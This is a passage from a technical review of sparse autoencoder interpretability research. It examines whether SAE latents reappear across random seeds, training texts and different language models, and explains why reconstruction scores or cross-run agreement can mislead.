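Training on more data increases agreement but may not remove all disagreement. In the GPT-2 study, the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations, and found that the fraction of shared latents rose from 2% with 5 million training activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at these smaller dataset sizes, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents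 have stabilised.

### What the unstable latents have in common

The latents that don't reappear tend to be less important. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between paired latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, with some frequently active latents also lacking a match. In GPT-2, unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and were more likely to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching off unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

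This is roughly what the atomic view predicts for an SAE that can represent only the more common atoms. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and the main directions of this part were similar across runs, so the unstable latents aren't simply noise. Separate runs may use different latents to describe the same part of each activation, as the manifold view predicts.

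However, this shared part of the space is large. By the study's measure, the unstable latents fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so they could include many manifolds, many atoms or both.

The study also shows that atoms themselves can produce this pattern. It used artificial data generated from 80 atoms in 32 dimensions and another 20 atoms that all lay in one plane. Separate runs agreed almost perfectly on the 80, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Atoms that share a plane violate the lower restricted isometry property, so Peng and colleagues' theorems don't cover them. Many of the latents for these 20 atoms probably pointed partly out of the plane. Twenty latents spread around the plane would nearly all be within 45 degrees of a latent from another run, so rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low agreement.

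A single run also seems to miss latents it could use. In the GPT-2 study, researchers pooled latents from several runs and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, its reconstruction was nearly the same as an ordinary SAE's, and its latents were more reproducible. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from initialization rather than the lack of a stable dictionary.

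### Different texts

If an SAE's latents mainly reflect its training text, changing the text should change them. Peng and colleagues tested this with the same two embedding models they used to compare widths. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, 64 active at a time, on five collections of text: the full collection, the datasets based on Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and the two parts of a random split of the datasets.

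Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions had a one-to-one match with a similarity of at least 0.7. When Peng and colleagues compared activity instead, the range was 22% to 61%. At most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis matched, with a median of 1%. Latents that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts.

Some of the collections overlap, which could raise the upper end of the range. But even a perfect set of atoms would probably not give 100%, because some of the Gemini latents had no match when only the seed changed. Changing the text may therefore have caused only part of the disagreement.

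The comparison with principal components is less informative than the size of the gap suggests. When two components explain almost the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate both within the plane they span. This instability makes principal components an easy baseline to beat, and their low agreement doesn't show how much SAEs would agree if there were no atoms.

### Different language models

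Peng and colleagues also compared the two models' widest SAEs, which have 131,072 latents each. The models' activations have different numbers of entries, so the researchers could compare only when latents fire. About 11,000 latents (8%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. Matches included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

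These matches are notable because nothing in the training encouraged the two SAEs to agree. But both SAEs learned from the same text, which came from datasets used to fine-tune one of the models. Any two competent models will also distinguish source-code comments from other text, even if one represents them with an atom and the other with a combination of features. The matches are therefore good evidence that the models represent many of the same distinctions, but weaker evidence that they use the same features to do so.

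In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models split text into tokens differently, so the method takes activations at points where all four have read the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same latents. During training, the latent activities computed from one model must also reconstruct the activations of the others.

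The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs trained for each model. When each model's encoder selected its 128 active latents independently, an average of 59 were common to all four models. The median correlation between a latent's activity in one model and its activity in another was about 0.79, 1.8 times as high as for the best-matching latents from separate SAEs.

Much of this agreement comes from the training loss, which rewards it. To test whether the latents also work for other models, Ognev and colleagues froze them and trained only an encoder and decoder for a new model. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which was not used in the original training, this reconstructed activations slightly better than a separate SAE. A common set of latents can therefore describe several models.

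The shared set of latents need not be the only such set, because the models could also share a dictionary of composites. The models also use the shared latents somewhat differently, as a measure of each latent's effect on output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues found two separate latents for "United" and caution that the number of latents overstates the number of concepts.

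### When agreement or a good score can mislead

SAEs can score well even when most of each direction is random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in which every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. One of these explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. Their random baselines scored 0.87 on a test of interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on such tests are therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the network's own directions.

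Comparing seeds is a stricter test. Suppose two latents, one from each of two constrained SAEs, start in perpendicular directions, and each moves as far as it can towards the same atom, which is perpendicular to both starting directions. Each final direction is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the atom, so the latents have a similarity of only $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and don't match, even though they have learned the same thing.

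If two latents start from the same direction and move towards unrelated atoms, but each keeps a similarity of 0.8 to that starting direction, their similarity to each other is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. That is almost enough to count as a match, although they have learned nothing in common. Agreement between runs is therefore informative only if the runs have different starting points. Paulo and Belrose report that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, which could inflate matches between them. Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs may also have shared their starting weights, because in two of the three matched pairs they show, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

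Agreement could also come from shared training text. To test this, the GPT-2 study repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same SAE design and settings. Few latents reappeared across seeds, although many still had convincing descriptions. The text and the SAE's training method are therefore not enough to produce the agreement seen in the trained model. The stable latents depend on something GPT-2 learned, which could be either an atom or a frequent combination of features.
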